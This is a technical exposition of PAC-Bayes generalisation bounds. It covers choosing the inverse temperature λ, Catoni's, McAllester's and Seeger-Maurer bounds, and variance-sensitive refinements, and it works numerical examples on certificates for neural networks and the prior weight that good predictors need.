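Example 2.1 of Alquier's tutorial misprints the formula for the best λ. For M predictors with equal prior weights and losses between 0 and 1, it gives √(8n/log(M/δ)), but the logarithm belongs in the numerator, as in Example 2.2. The limit derived in Example 2.1 is correct and follows only from the corrected λ. In the two-predictor example, the misprinted formula gives λ = 33 and a bound of 0.120, twice the bound from the correct formula.

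### Why tuning λ on the data has a price

The best λ depends on the KL term, which usually depends on the data. Suppose the prior gives the two predictors weights of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of equal weights. The best λ is 111 if the favoured predictor turns out to be the good one and 146 if the other does. The user must choose λ before seeing the training errors, and so cannot know which value is best.

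As the proof showed, the bound can fail on different samples for different values of λ, so a user who picks λ after seeing the data may get a bound that fails with probability above δ. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders* (2025) makes the same objection, noting that a λ optimised on the data would be a random variable, whereas the theorem assumes a fixed number.

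Sometimes it is best to guess λ in advance. With prior weights of 0.9 and 0.1, λ = 121 gives a bound within about 0.001 of the ideal one in both cases. Guessing works less well for large models, where the KL term may turn out to be a hundred or ten thousand.

The standard remedy is a union bound over k values of λ listed beforehand, which gives each value an equal share of δ and adds log k to the KL term. Values below 1 are useless, as Catoni observes, because log(1/δ)/λ alone then exceeds 1 for any δ up to 0.37. Values above n are rarely needed, because the best λ exceeds n only if K is more than n/8, and the gap is then above 0.25.

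An arithmetic grid contains every whole number from 1 to n and adds log n to the KL term. With n = 500 that is 6.21, nearly nine times the KL term in the example, and the bound rises from 0.061 to 0.100. Most of these values are unnecessary, since neighbouring ones such as 120 and 121 give almost the same bound. A geometric grid contains only the powers of e between 1 and n. Alquier traces its use in PAC-Bayes bounds to John Langford and Rich Caruana, and Catoni adopted it too. For n = 500 it has seven values, from 1 to 403, and adds log 7, or 1.95. One of them, 148, is close to the best value, and the bound is 0.075. In general the added term is about log log n, which is only about 3 for a billion examples.

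If the best λ falls between two powers of e, one of them is within a factor of √e of it, and using that power adds at most 13% to the gap. Published formulas often look worse than this. Alquier's version for a continuous range of λ multiplies the KL term and the logarithms by e to cover the worst case of rounding λ down to the grid. The resulting formula holds for every λ between 1 and n, but evaluating the bound directly at the seven grid points avoids the extra factor.

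The shares of δ can be unequal. Catoni uses all the powers of a number larger than 1 and gives the k-th power, counting from zero, the share 1/((k+1)(k+2)). These shares add up to exactly 1, so the list of powers can be infinite. The shares act as a prior over λ, and a user who expects a certain KL term can put more weight near the matching value of λ, as with the prior over predictors. With powers of e, λ ≈ 148 corresponds to k = 5, so log(1/δ) grows by log 42, and the bound in the example is 0.087.

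The best λ generally lies between the points of a grid, so a grid over λ cannot give an exact formula without λ. To avoid this, *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) applies the union bound to possible outcomes, such as ranges in which the KL term might fall, and works out the best parameter for each range in advance. Other bounds hold for all λ at once.

### McAllester's bound without λ

McAllester's bound has a square root in place of λ, so the user never has to choose λ. The minimum of λ/(8n) + K/λ over all λ is √(K/(2n)), so Catoni's bound would become a square-root bound if the user could choose the best λ for each posterior without adding any terms. McAllester's bound does add terms, which are log n + 2 in the 2003 version and, as Alquier states it, 2.5·log n + 8 in the 1999 version. The table compares the options on the two-predictor example, with all the posterior's weight on the good predictor.

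| Bound | Added to KL + log(1/δ) | Limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Catoni, λ = 121 fixed in advance | 0 | 0.061 |
| Catoni, geometric grid of 7 values | 1.95 | 0.075 |
| Catoni, all powers of e | 3.74 | 0.087 |
| Catoni, arithmetic grid of 500 values | 6.21 | 0.100 |
| McAllester 2003 | 8.21 | 0.109 |
| McAllester 1999 | 23.54 | 0.165 |

Alquier concludes that a geometric grid always gives a tighter bound than McAllester's for large n, since log log n grows more slowly than log n, but that McAllester's smaller constants can make his bound tighter on small samples. Whether they do depends on the factor of e. With it included, the geometric grid gives 0.122 in the example, compared with McAllester's 0.109.

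Catoni's bound is also easier to minimise. Its penalty is proportional to the KL term, so the best posterior has an explicit formula. The square-root bound has no such direct solution, so Alquier replaces the square root with its linear form and minimises over ρ and λ together. The solution is again a Gibbs posterior, but its inverse temperature depends on the data, and finding it takes more work.

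### The best guarantee and the best predictions

In the two-predictor example, the Gibbs posteriors at λ = 121 and λ = 1000 both put practically all their weight on the good predictor, so their predictions are nearly the same. However, the bound is 0.061 at λ = 121 and 0.254 at λ = 1000. The whole increase comes from the term λ/(8n), which does not depend on the quality of the posterior.

λ does two jobs here. It sets the temperature of the posterior, and it is also a parameter of the inequality that certifies the posterior. The two values need not agree, since the bound holds for every posterior, including a Gibbs posterior at some other temperature. The posterior trained at λ = 1000 can be certified with λ = 121, and its limit is then 0.061 as well. Alquier makes a related point about the single predictor with the lowest training error, which stays the same whatever λ the user puts into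 its bound. For the Gibbs posterior, a poor λ hurts the predictions too, and Alquier warns that if the bound is loose, the λ that minimises it will probably predict badly.

Experiments with neural networks support the warning. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise that approximately samples from the Gibbs posterior. They trained at many inverse temperatures λ, on both true and random labels, and compared the errors with an earlier bound whose penalty grows with λ regardless of the data. On random labels, the network began to overfit heavily once λ exceeded the number of training examples. A bound that holds for all data has to allow for this, so it becomes vacuous by that point. On true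 labels, the Gibbs posterior reached its lowest risk only at much larger λ, where the bound was already vacuous.

Maurer (2025) notes in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* that, with 10,000 examples, a bound of this kind guarantees a generalisation gap of 0.01 only if λ is about 100. At that temperature the network has hardly learned anything. Most known bounds for the Gibbs posterior are vacuous for λ above n, although the posterior still generalises there on easy data.

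Certifying such cold posteriors requires their actual KL term, which is hard to compute for a network. Maurer and colleagues estimate it from the area under the training-error curve. They trained networks on 8,000 images at inverse temperatures λ up to 64,000, where the term λ/(8n) alone would equal 1. On the task of telling MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, the training error for true labels fell from 0.5 to 0.17 at λ = 500 and to 0.1 at λ = 1000. For random labels it fell much more slowly. The estimated bounds stayed close to the test error for true labels and above 0.5 for random ones. These bounds are not rigorous guarantees, because the training method only approximates the Gibbs posterior. To compensate, Maurer and colleagues scaled the KL estimates by a factor chosen so that the bound for random labels was at least 0.5, and they justify the factor mainly by its success in experiments.

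Research on prediction alone, without guarantees, also tends to favour low temperatures for neural networks. *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors* (Pitas and Arbel, 2023) approximates the posteriors of realistic models by Gaussians and finds that the coldest temperature often gives the best test accuracy. Where some randomness improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, it reduced accuracy. For ordinary statistical models with plenty of data, the choice of temperature may hardly matter. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) proves that as the posterior concentrates around one parameter value, a range of temperatures gives indistinguishable predictions. The posterior of a network with far more weights than training examples need not concentrate this way, so the theorem does not contradict Pitas and Arbel's result.

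## Tighter versions of the bound and the role of loss variance

The term λ/(8n), which makes Catoni's bound vacuous at low temperatures, comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the largest possible loss variance, 1/4. The 0-1 loss of a predictor with risk R has variance R(1−R). This is 1/4 when R is 0.5, but when R is 0.01 it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller.

Suppose a predictor has a risk of 0.03. Hoeffding's inequality bounds its probability of making ten or fewer mistakes on 1000 examples by 0.45, while a calculation using the actual distribution of the 0-1 loss bounds it by 0.0001. A low training error is therefore much stronger evidence of a low risk than Hoeffding's inequality implies.

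Suppose there are 60,000 training examples, as in MNIST, and the posterior has an average training error of 0.01 and a KL term of 500. With δ = 0.05, K = KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ) is 503. The best λ for the simple form is √(8nK), or about 15,500, which gives a bound of 0.075. The training error contributes 0.010, and λ/(8n) and K/λ contribute 0.032 each.

### Bernstein's inequality in the 2004 preprint

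Bernstein's inequality, which Catoni used in the 2004 preprint to account for the loss variance V, follows from the identity

e^x = 1 + x + x²·g(x), where g(x) = (e^x − 1 − x)/x².

The function g increases with x and is close to 1/2 near zero. Write a for λ/n, and set x = a(R(θ) − U), where U is the loss of θ on one example. The average of x over examples is zero, the average of x² is a²V, and x never exceeds a. The average of e^x is therefore at most 1 + a²·g(a)·V, which is at most exp(a²·g(a)·V). Multiplying over n independent examples gives

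E_S[exp(λ(R(θ) − r(θ)))] ≤ exp(n·a²·g(a)·V(θ)).

The rest of the proof of Catoni's bound does not change, and the result is

E_ρ[R(θ)] ≤ E_ρ[r(θ)] + a·g(a)·E_ρ[V(θ)] + K/λ.

For small a, the middle term is close to the λV/(2n) given earlier. The user does not know V, but for any loss between 0 and 1 it is at most R(θ). Putting R(θ) in its place and solving for the risk gives

E_ρ[R(θ)] ≤ (E_ρ[r(θ)] + K/λ) / (1 − a·g(a)),

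which holds as long as a·g(a) is below 1, that is, for λ up to about 1.25n. In the example the best choice is a = 0.55, and the limit is 0.038, half that of the simple form.

### The exact calculation of 2007

With the 0-1 loss there is no need to approximate. The loss U is 1 with probability R and 0 otherwise, so the average of exp(−aU) is 1 − (1 − e^−a)R. Over n independent examples,

E_S[exp(−λ r(θ))] = (1 − (1 − e^−a)·R(θ))^n.

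Catoni's monograph turns this into a statement about risk and training error with the function

Φ_a(p) = −(1/a)·log(1 − (1 − e^−a)·p).

The right-hand side above equals exp(−λΦ_a(R(θ))), so

E_S[exp(λ(Φ_a(R(θ)) − r(θ)))] = 1.

In the simple proof, the corresponding average of W(θ) is at most 1 and usually well below it. The equality means that the exact calculation adds no slack at this step. For other losses between 0 and 1, the equality becomes an upper bound, because the curve exp(−aU) lies below the straight line joining its endpoints.

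Averaging over the prior, changing to the posterior and applying Markov's inequality, as in the simple proof, gives E_ρ[Φ_a(R(θ))] ≤ E_ρ[r(θ)] + K/λ. Since Φ_a is convex, Jensen's inequality allows Φ_a(E_ρ[R(θ)]) on the left. Solving for the risk then gives Theorem 1.2.6 of the monograph. With probability at least 1−δ, for all posteriors simultaneously,

E_ρ[R(θ)] ≤ (1 − exp(−a·E_ρ[r(θ)] − K/n)) / (1 − exp(−a)).

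In the example, a = 1.1 gives

(1 − exp(−0.011 − 0.00838)) / (1 − exp(−1.1)) = 0.0192/0.667 = 0.029.

The simple form gives 0.075 for the same posterior, prior and data. The 2007 form improves on this partly because it can use a larger λ, here 66,000. At the simple form's best λ of 15,500, the 2007 form gives 0.048. At λ = 66,000, the simple form gives 0.155.

The 2007 form can also certify colder posteriors. At λ = 10n, the simple form is vacuous because the term λ/(8n) alone is 1.25. The 2007 form gives 0.103, because in this form a large λ mainly multiplies the training error, which is small.

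Tighter forms of the bound help less when the training error is high. Catoni's own example is a single fixed predictor with a training error of 0.2 on 1000 examples and δ = 0.01. The bound is 0.2402 at λ = 234, compared with 0.248 from Hoeffding's inequality. If the posterior in the larger example had a training error of 0.4 instead of 0.01, the simple form would give 0.465 and the 2007 form would give 0.464 at best.

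Catoni also gives an approximate formula for the best λ. With q for the average training error, it is

λ ≈ √(2nK / (q(1−q))).

Replacing q(1−q) with 1/4 gives √(8nK), the best λ for the simple form. In the example, the formula gives a = 1.3, and the limit is still 0.029.

Since 1 − exp(−x) is at most x, the theorem has a simpler linear version,

E_ρ[R(θ)] ≤ (a/(1 − e^−a))·(E_ρ[r(θ)] + K/λ).

Equation 3.3 of Alquier's tutorial omits the minus sign in the exponent of this version. That makes the factor in front negative, so the bound on the error rate in the example would be −0.010 instead of the correct 0.029.

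*Fast-rate PAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds via Shifted Rademacher Processes* (2019) points out that the correct factor exceeds 1 for every positive a. If a is fixed at 1.1 and the training error is 0.2, the bound stays at or above 0.296 for any number of examples n. For the bound to approach the training error, a must shrink as n grows, which slows the decline of the KL term.

### The binary KL bound

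John Langford and Matthias Seeger published a PAC-Bayes bound without any λ in 2001, and Andreas Maurer sharpened it in 2004. Write q for E_ρ[r(θ)] and p for E_ρ[R(θ)]. With probability at least 1−δ, for all posteriors simultaneously and at least eight examples,

kl(q‖p) ≤ (K + log(2√n))/n, where kl(q‖p) = q·log(q/p) + (1−q)·log((1−q)/(1−p)).

The function kl is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities q and p. The limit on the risk is the largest p that satisfies the inequality. It has no closed-form expression, but a computer can quickly find it numerically. In the example, log(2√n) is 6.2 and the limit is 0.0289.

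This Seeger-Maurer bound looks quite different from the 2007 form, but the two are nearly the same. Rearranged, the 2007 form for a given a is

−log(1 − (1 − e^−a)·p) − a·q ≤ K/n.

When p is larger than q, the left-hand side is greatest at

a = log(p(1−q) / (q(1−p))),

and its value there is exactly kl(q‖p). The best a therefore gives the same limit as solving kl(q‖p) = K/n. In the example the best a is 1.08 and the limit is 0.0288.

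The only difference is the term log(2√n), which is there because a is not chosen in advance. Catoni explains in his 2012 notes why an extra term is needed. For a single predictor chosen before the data, the best a depends only on the predictor's risk, which is the same for every sample, so the optimised limit holds without an extra term. With a posterior, however, p itself varies with the sample. Catoni's remedy is to choose λ from a grid. If the grid consists of the powers of e, with the unequal shares of δ from the monograph, the closest value is e^11, or 59,874. This adds 5.05 to K, and the limit is again 0.0289.

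The extra term, log(2√n), matters more when K is small. In the earlier example with two predictors and 500 training examples, K is 3.69 and the extra term is 3.80, so it roughly doubles the penalty.

Pascal Germain and colleagues put these bounds into one family in 2009. Take any convex function D(q, p) that measures how far apart a training error and a risk are. With probability at least 1−δ, for all posteriors simultaneously,

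D(q, p) ≤ (K + log M)/n, where M = E_S E_π[exp(n·D(r(θ), R(θ)))].

The proof is the one for Catoni's bound with n·D in the exponent, and M is the average that the proof has to control. Each bound so far corresponds to a choice of D:

| D(q, p) | M | Resulting bound |
|---|---|---|
| a(p − q) | at most exp(λ²/(8n)) | simple form |
| −log(1 − (1 − e^−a)p) − aq | at most 1 | 2007 form |
| kl(q‖p) | at most 2√n | Seeger-Maurer |

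Alquier reports a study of whether some other D could do strictly better than the binary KL, and concludes that none seems to give a smaller limit on average, apart from the logarithmic term. The binary KL bound remains a common starting point. For example, *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) derives a square-root bound from it.

The link between the two bounds also removes the need to fix λ in advance. Since kl(q‖p) is the maximum over a, an upper bound on it also bounds the expression for every a. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* uses this to strengthen the 2007 form so that it holds for all λ > 0 simultaneously. This adds the logarithmic term of the Seeger-Maurer bound, which is at most log(2√n). A user can then try any number of λ values after seeing the data and report the smallest bound.

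For each λ, the Gibbs posterior minimises the strengthened bound. By the same link, the posterior that minimises the Seeger-Maurer bound is also a Gibbs posterior, with a λ that depends on the data. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, list this among the main consequences of the connection. It is not apparent from the binary KL bound alone, because that bound has no closed formula to minimise.

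### From 1/√n to 1/n

The improvement is largest when the posterior makes no training errors. With q = 0 the 2007 form is (1 − exp(−K/n))/(1 − exp(−a)), and letting a grow without limit gives

E_ρ[R(θ)] ≤ 1 − exp(−K/n),

which is slightly less than K/n. Catoni's monograph states this for all posteriors with zero training error simultaneously. For a single predictor the reason is simple. A predictor with risk R gets all n examples right with probability (1−R)^n. Setting this equal to its share π(θ)·δ of the failure probability and solving for R gives the formula, with log(1/π(θ)) as the KL term.

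In the two-predictor example, the limit for a posterior on the good predictor is 0.0074, compared with 0.061 from the simple form. With four times as many examples and the same K, the simple form's limit halves to 0.030, while the new limit falls to a quarter, 0.0018. Statisticians call the first rate, 1/√n, slow and the second, 1/n, fast. In practice the KL term often grows with n as well, so the decline can be slower than either rate.

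Between these extremes, the loss variance determines the mix. Catoni's 2012 notes show that the largest p with kl(q‖p) ≤ K/n is close to

q + √(2q(1−q)K/n).

It can exceed this by at most 2(1−q)K/n and fall short by at most qK/n. The square-root term declines at the slow rate, but it is proportional to the standard deviation of the loss. It is smaller than K/n when the predictor makes fewer than about K/2 mistakes on the training set. The example has 600 mistakes and K/2 is 252, so the square-root term still accounts for 0.013 of the 0.019 gap between the training error and the limit.

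The binary KL bound can't be solved by hand, so several authors have replaced it with looser formulas. With b = (K + log(2√n))/n, Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p−q)², gives p ≤ q + √(b/2), which is McAllester's bound with better constants. It again treats the loss variance as 1/4, and it gives 0.075 in the example.

Ilya Tolstikhin and Yevgeny Seldin's 2013 formula keeps the dependence on training error:

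p ≤ q + √(2qb) + 2b.

In the example this is 0.040. Both terms in Alquier's Theorem 3.4 have 2n where they should have n, although the inequality just before the theorem is correct. The misprinted version gives 0.028, which is lower than the 0.0289 from the bound it is supposed to loosen. Catoni's 2012 notes contain a similar formula for training errors up to one half, with √(2q(1−q)) in place of √(2q). Its logarithmic term is only log(log(n)²), or 4.8 in the example, and it also gives 0.040.

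Niklas Thiemann and colleagues published a version in 2017 that is easier to minimise. It starts from a refinement of Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ (p−q)²/(2p), which gives p ≤ q + √(2pb). For any positive c, the square root is at most cp/2 + b/c. Collecting the terms in p gives, for every c between 0 and 2,

p ≤ (q + b/c) / (1 − c/2).

The bound holds for all c simultaneously because it follows from one inequality that does not involve c. For a fixed c, the best posterior is the Gibbs posterior with inverse temperature λ = cn. For a fixed posterior, the best value is

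c = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 2q/b)).

The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) recommend this form because the user can alternate between the two steps. In the example, the best c is 0.71 and the limit is 0.034.

All of these formulas work from the training error, so they assume the loss has the largest variance possible for its mean. The 0-1 loss does have this variance, but a loss that takes intermediate values can vary much less. If a predictor's loss is 0.3 on every example, its variance is zero, yet the formulas use 0.21. For such cases, Tolstikhin and Seldin also proved an empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the variance measured on the sample.

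### Better formulas and better-trained networks

Two further formulas come from García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*. One removes a b from Tolstikhin and Seldin's formula, leaving q + √(2qb) + b. The other sharpens the refined Pinsker inequality to

kl(q‖p) ≥ (p−q)² / (2p(1−q)).

They present this inequality as new, but it already appears as a step in a proof in Catoni's 2012 notes, along with the resulting limit on p. The table compares the formulas for the case with 60,000 training examples.

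| Bound | Limit on the risk |
|---|---|
| McAllester's form, from Pinsker's inequality | 0.0751 |
| Simple form, best λ | 0.0747 |
| Tolstikhin and Seldin | 0.0400 |
| Bernstein, a = 0.55 | 0.0379 |
| Thiemann and colleagues, best c | 0.0340 |
| Sharpened refined Pinsker | 0.0338 |
| García-Pérez and colleagues, q + √(2qb) + b | 0.0315 |
| Seeger-Maurer, solved numerically | 0.0289 |
| 2007 form, a = 1.1 | 0.0288 |

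García-Pérez and colleagues map which of the closed formulas is tightest for each value of the training error q and of b. Their shortened formula is tightest when q and b are both small, and the sharpened Pinsker formula is tightest when q is large. The plain Pinsker formula is tightest over the largest area of the map.

Someone who only needs a certificate for a finished posterior can solve the Seeger-Maurer bound numerically and ignore the approximations. Closed formulas matter for training, where gradient descent needs to know how the limit changes with the posterior. García-Pérez and colleagues avoid them here too, by differentiating the Seeger-Maurer limit implicitly. They generalise a method that Germain and colleagues had used for linear classifiers. The resulting gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of

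a·E_ρ[r(θ)] + KL(ρ‖π)/n,

with a = log(p(1−q)/(q(1−p))), where p is the current limit. This is the best a for the 2007 form, so each training step is a step on Catoni's objective with a freshly tuned λ.

They tested three training objectives on MNIST with a fully connected network, a Gaussian prior and δ = 0.025: the refined Pinsker formula without the new factor, the shortened formula, and the Seeger-Maurer bound itself. Training needs a smooth loss, so they minimised a bounded version of cross-entropy. They then computed every certificate for the 0-1 error from the Seeger-Maurer bound, so any difference between certificates comes from the posteriors that training produced. They later adjusted the gradient to target the 0-1 error, and in a further experiment also tuned the weight of the KL term.

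| Training objective | Cross-entropy | Adjusted for 0-1 error | KL weight tuned as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined Pinsker | 0.425 | 0.345 | 0.315 |
| Shortened formula | 0.335 | 0.329 | 0.315 |
| Seeger-Maurer | 0.356 | 0.325 | 0.315 |

The choice of formula changes the certificate by up to nine percentage points before tuning but makes no difference afterward, because a better weight on the KL term makes up for a loose formula. The exact gradient helps mostly by avoiding the search for that weight.

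The networks' training errors were also too high for the loss variance to help much. With the shortened formula and cross-entropy, the posterior had a training error of 0.174 and a KL/n of 0.065. The certificate was 0.335, while McAllester's form would have given about 0.355.

The formula mattered more on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With a four-layer convolutional network of 9,946 parameters, the certificates were 0.841 for refined Pinsker, 0.745 for the shortened formula and 0.738 for Seeger-Maurer. With a five-layer network of 12,266 parameters, training on either closed formula left the posterior at the prior, and the certificate was above 0.9, the error rate of random guessing. Training with the exact gradient gave 0.756. García-Pérez and colleagues present these as the first non-vacuous certificates for neural networks on CIFAR-10, excluding those with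 data-dependent priors. Larger networks gave vacuous certificates and a KL term of zero. They attribute this to the KL term growing with the number of parameters even when the network effectively uses far fewer.

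## How much weight the prior must give to good predictors

If the posterior that minimises a bound barely moves away from the prior and the certificate is still poor, the prior may be giving too little weight to predictors with a low training error. How much weight is enough follows from the smallest value that Catoni's bound can take for a given λ:

−(1/λ)·log E_π[exp(−λ r(θ))] + λ/(8n) + log(1/δ)/λ.

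The data affect the best certificate only through how the prior spreads its weight over training errors. A spam filter and an image classifier with the same n, δ and λ therefore have the same best certificate if their priors spread weight over training errors in the same way.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that the best posterior keeps the prior's proportions among predictors with equal training error. This holds for every bound that depends on the posterior only through its average training error and a divergence such as KL, including McAllester's bound, the Seeger-Maurer bound and Catoni's 2007 bound. If two predictors have the same training error and the same prior weight, moving posterior weight from one to the other doesn't change the average training error, and the KL term is smallest when they share the weight equally. Choosing a distribution over millions of network weights therefore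 reduces to choosing how much probability to give each level of training error.

Their second theorem is that moving prior weight from predictors with higher training error to predictors with lower training error never worsens the best certificate. For Catoni's bound, this follows from the formula because exp(−λ r) increases as the training error r decreases.

### Why the prior's average error is a poor guide

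A prior with a much lower average training error can give a worse bound. In the earlier example with two predictors and 500 training examples, the prior's average training error is 25% and the bound at λ = 100 is 0.062. If the prior instead puts all its weight on a single predictor with a training error of 10%, the posterior has to equal the prior, so the KL term is zero and the bound is 0.100 + 0.025 + 0.030 = 0.155.

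The reason is that exp(−λ r) falls steeply as r grows. At λ = 100 it is 1 for an error-free predictor and 0.000045 for one with a training error of 10%. Putting half of the prior's weight on an error-free predictor therefore adds far more to the prior's average of exp(−λ r) than putting all of it on a mediocre one. How bad the bad predictor is hardly affects the bound. If it were wrong on every example instead of half of them, the prior's average error would rise to 50%, but the bound would still be 0.062.

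Among priors with an average error of 10%, the one that puts all its weight on a single predictor gives the loosest bound. This follows from Jensen's inequality, since the exponential is convex. The prior with the tightest bound, 0.056, puts 90% of its weight on error-free predictors and 10% on predictors that are always wrong.

PAC-Bayes bounds can improve on the prior in this way because the prior includes many predictors. Picard-Weibel and colleagues contrast this with a simpler method that starts from one predictor θ₀, whose risk is at most r(θ₀) + B. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance between predictors, the risk of a predictor θ at distance d is at most r(θ) + B + 2Ld. But r(θ) is at least r(θ₀) − Ld, so this new limit is at least r(θ₀) + B + Ld, and moving away from θ₀ never lowers the limit. They find the same defect in a PAC-Bayes bound that replaces the KL term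 with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to travel. The KL term, by contrast, ignores distance altogether, as Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out, so the guarantee is vacuous if the learning method ever returns a predictor to which the prior gives no density, even if the prior covers others very close to it.

### How much weight is enough

Let A be a set of predictors with total prior weight π(A), and let the posterior be the prior restricted to A and rescaled. The ratio ρ(θ)/π(θ) is then 1/π(A) everywhere on A, so KL(ρ‖π) = log(1/π(A)). If every predictor in A has zero training error, the bound at the best λ is

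√((log(1/π(A)) + log(1/δ)) / (2n)).

Picard-Weibel and colleagues use n = 60,000, the size of the MNIST training set, and δ = 0.035. With these values, a prior weight of 5.3×10⁻¹¹ on error-free predictors gives a KL term of 23.7 and certifies an error rate of at most 1.5%. A far smaller weight of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴³⁴, still certifies an error rate of at most 9.1%.

The user has to fix λ without knowing π(A), but can choose it based on a target G. Setting λ = 4nG makes the term λ/(8n) equal to G/2, and the remaining term is at most G/2 whenever KL + log(1/δ) is at most 2nG². For a target of 1.5%, λ is 3,600.

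Catoni turns one trained classifier into a posterior by restricting the prior to the set A of predictors that give the same answers as the classifier on every training input. In a two-class problem with n training inputs, there are at most (en/h)^h such sets, where e is about 2.718 and h is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. If the trained classifier's set has at least an average share of the prior's weight, the KL term is at most h·log(en/h). For h = 10 and n = 60,000, this limit is 97, which gives a certificate of 2.9% for a classifier with no training errors. A prior that gives the set more than an average share of its weight gives a lower certificate.

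For some small families of predictors, the user can guarantee prior weight near the best predictor without knowing anything about the labels. Suppose that each rule answers "yes" when a measurement exceeds some threshold, and that the user knows the distribution of the measurement. The user can then choose a grid of 512 thresholds so that every possible threshold rule disagrees with some rule on the grid on at most 0.1% of inputs. Catoni spreads the prior over grids of increasing fineness, and this one, the tenth, gets 1/110 of the weight. Each of its rules has a prior weight of 1/56,320, so the KL term is 10.9. With the same n and δ as before, the bound adds 1.1 percentage points to the training error, whatever the labels are. The training error is high if no threshold separates the two classes well.

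### How much weight is needed

Now suppose that the best posterior achieves a certificate of G. Setting the smallest value of the bound to at most G and rearranging gives

E_π[exp(−λ r(θ))] ≥ exp(λ²/(8n) − λG)/δ.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 4nG, where it equals exp(−2nG²)/δ, so the average on the left must be at least that large whichever λ the user picked.

To get from the average to a weight, let p be the prior weight on predictors with a training error below G. These contribute at most p to the average, and all others together contribute at most exp(−λG). So p is at least the right-hand side above minus exp(−λG). Since exp(−λG) is at most δ times that right-hand side,

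p ≥ (1−δ)·exp(−2nG²)/δ.

For G = 0.015 the exponent is −27, so exp(−2nG²)/δ is 5.4×10⁻¹¹ and p must be at least 5.2×10⁻¹¹. Almost the same weight was enough earlier, but there it had to be on error-free predictors.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues state in Theorem 3 that, for any α between 0 and 1, the prior must put a weight of at least α·exp(−2nG²)/δ on predictors with a training error of at most G/(1−α). With α = 0.1 and the same target, this weight is 5.4×10⁻¹² on predictors with errors up to 1.67% (the paper gives 5.3×10⁻¹² and 1.65%). Their numerical calculation gives a stricter condition, a weight of 5.3×10⁻¹¹ on predictors with errors below 1%.

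If every predictor had the same training error, the KL term could be zero, but the bound would still add √(log(1/δ)/(2n)), or 0.53 percentage points. To certify 1.5%, that training error could be at most 0.97%, which is why the required weight changes abruptly near 1%.

For the same reason, no prior can give a bound below 0.53% in this setting. If λ is below 231 or above 6,969, λ/(8n) and log(1/δ)/λ add up to more than 1.5%, so even a prior that puts all its weight on error-free predictors would miss the target.

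### What uninformed priors achieve

Whether a weight of 5×10⁻¹¹ is hard to reach depends on the prior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculate the weight on good predictors for several priors that contain no information about the labels. If a predictor's answer for each MNIST image is an independent random digit, the chance of fewer than 1.65% mistakes is below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. If instead every predictor groups the images perfectly by digit and only the names of the groups are random, one in 10! predictors is fully correct. This gives a weight of 2.8×10⁻⁷, which is more than the required 5×10⁻¹¹.

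As an intermediate case, they divide each digit into equally large clusters and let the prior label each cluster at random. With 20 clusters, one wrong label gives an error of 5%, so all 20 must be right, and the prior gives good predictors a weight of 10⁻²⁰. (The paper prints 1.9×10⁻²⁰, an upper bound.) This is well below the required weight, which they take as a sign that the condition is hard to meet without information about the labels.

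However, the certificate depends on the weight only through its logarithm, so it weakens slowly as the weight shrinks. The table gives the best value of the simple form for these priors. It uses a λ set in advance, which is possible because the prior gives the correct labelling the same weight whichever labelling that is.

| Prior | Weight on error-free predictors | Best certificate |
|---|---|---|
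| 10 correct groups, shuffled names | 2.8×10⁻⁷ | 1.2% |
| 20 clusters, random labels | 10⁻²⁰ | 2.0% |
| 100 clusters, random labels | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 4.4% |
| 400 clusters, random labels | 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ | 8.8% |
| Every image labelled at random | 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ | above 90% |

The prior with 20 clusters falls short of the required weight by more than nine orders of magnitude, which loosens the bound by half a percentage point. These priors are useful because of their clusters, but someone would have to know before training which images belong together, and every cluster would have to contain a single digit. The calculation is pessimistic in another respect, since it treats two clusters of the same digit as no more alike than clusters of different digits.

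### What the tighter forms ask for

The threshold of 5×10⁻¹¹ applies to the simple form of Catoni's bound. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that a tighter bound would lower it, and the difference is very large. For a posterior with no training errors, the 2007 form gives 1 − exp(−(KL + log(1/δ))/n), so a prior weight of (1−G)ⁿ/δ on error-free predictors is enough to certify G. Rearranging the 2007 form as above shows that certifying G also requires E_π[exp(−λ r(θ))] to be at least this large for every λ. The table compares the two forms, again for n = 60,000 and δ = 0.035.

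| Target | Weight on error-free predictors, simple form | Weight on error-free predictors, 2007 form |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2×10⁻⁴ | 4×10⁻²⁶¹ |
| 1.5% | 5×10⁻¹¹ | 4×10⁻³⁹³ |
| 5% | 1.5×10⁻¹²⁹ | 7×10⁻¹³³⁶ |
| 10% | 2×10⁻⁵²⁰ | 10⁻²⁷⁴⁴ |

The prior with 400 randomly labelled clusters has a certificate of 8.8% in the simple form and 1.5% in the 2007 form. Picard-Weibel and colleagues' figures for MNIST therefore reflect Hoeffding's inequality more than what PAC-Bayes bounds require in general.

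The gap narrows when the good predictors make some mistakes. If their training error is 1%, the simple form can't certify an error of 1.5% with any prior, because it adds at least 0.53 percentage points. The 2007 form can, but the prior weight it requires rises from 4×10⁻³⁹³ to 3×10⁻²⁴.

The first two theorems also cover the tighter forms, so this doesn't affect them. They don't cover bounds that use more than the average training error, such as Tolstikhin and Seldin's empirical Bernstein bound, which also uses the loss variance.

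### Real labels and random labels

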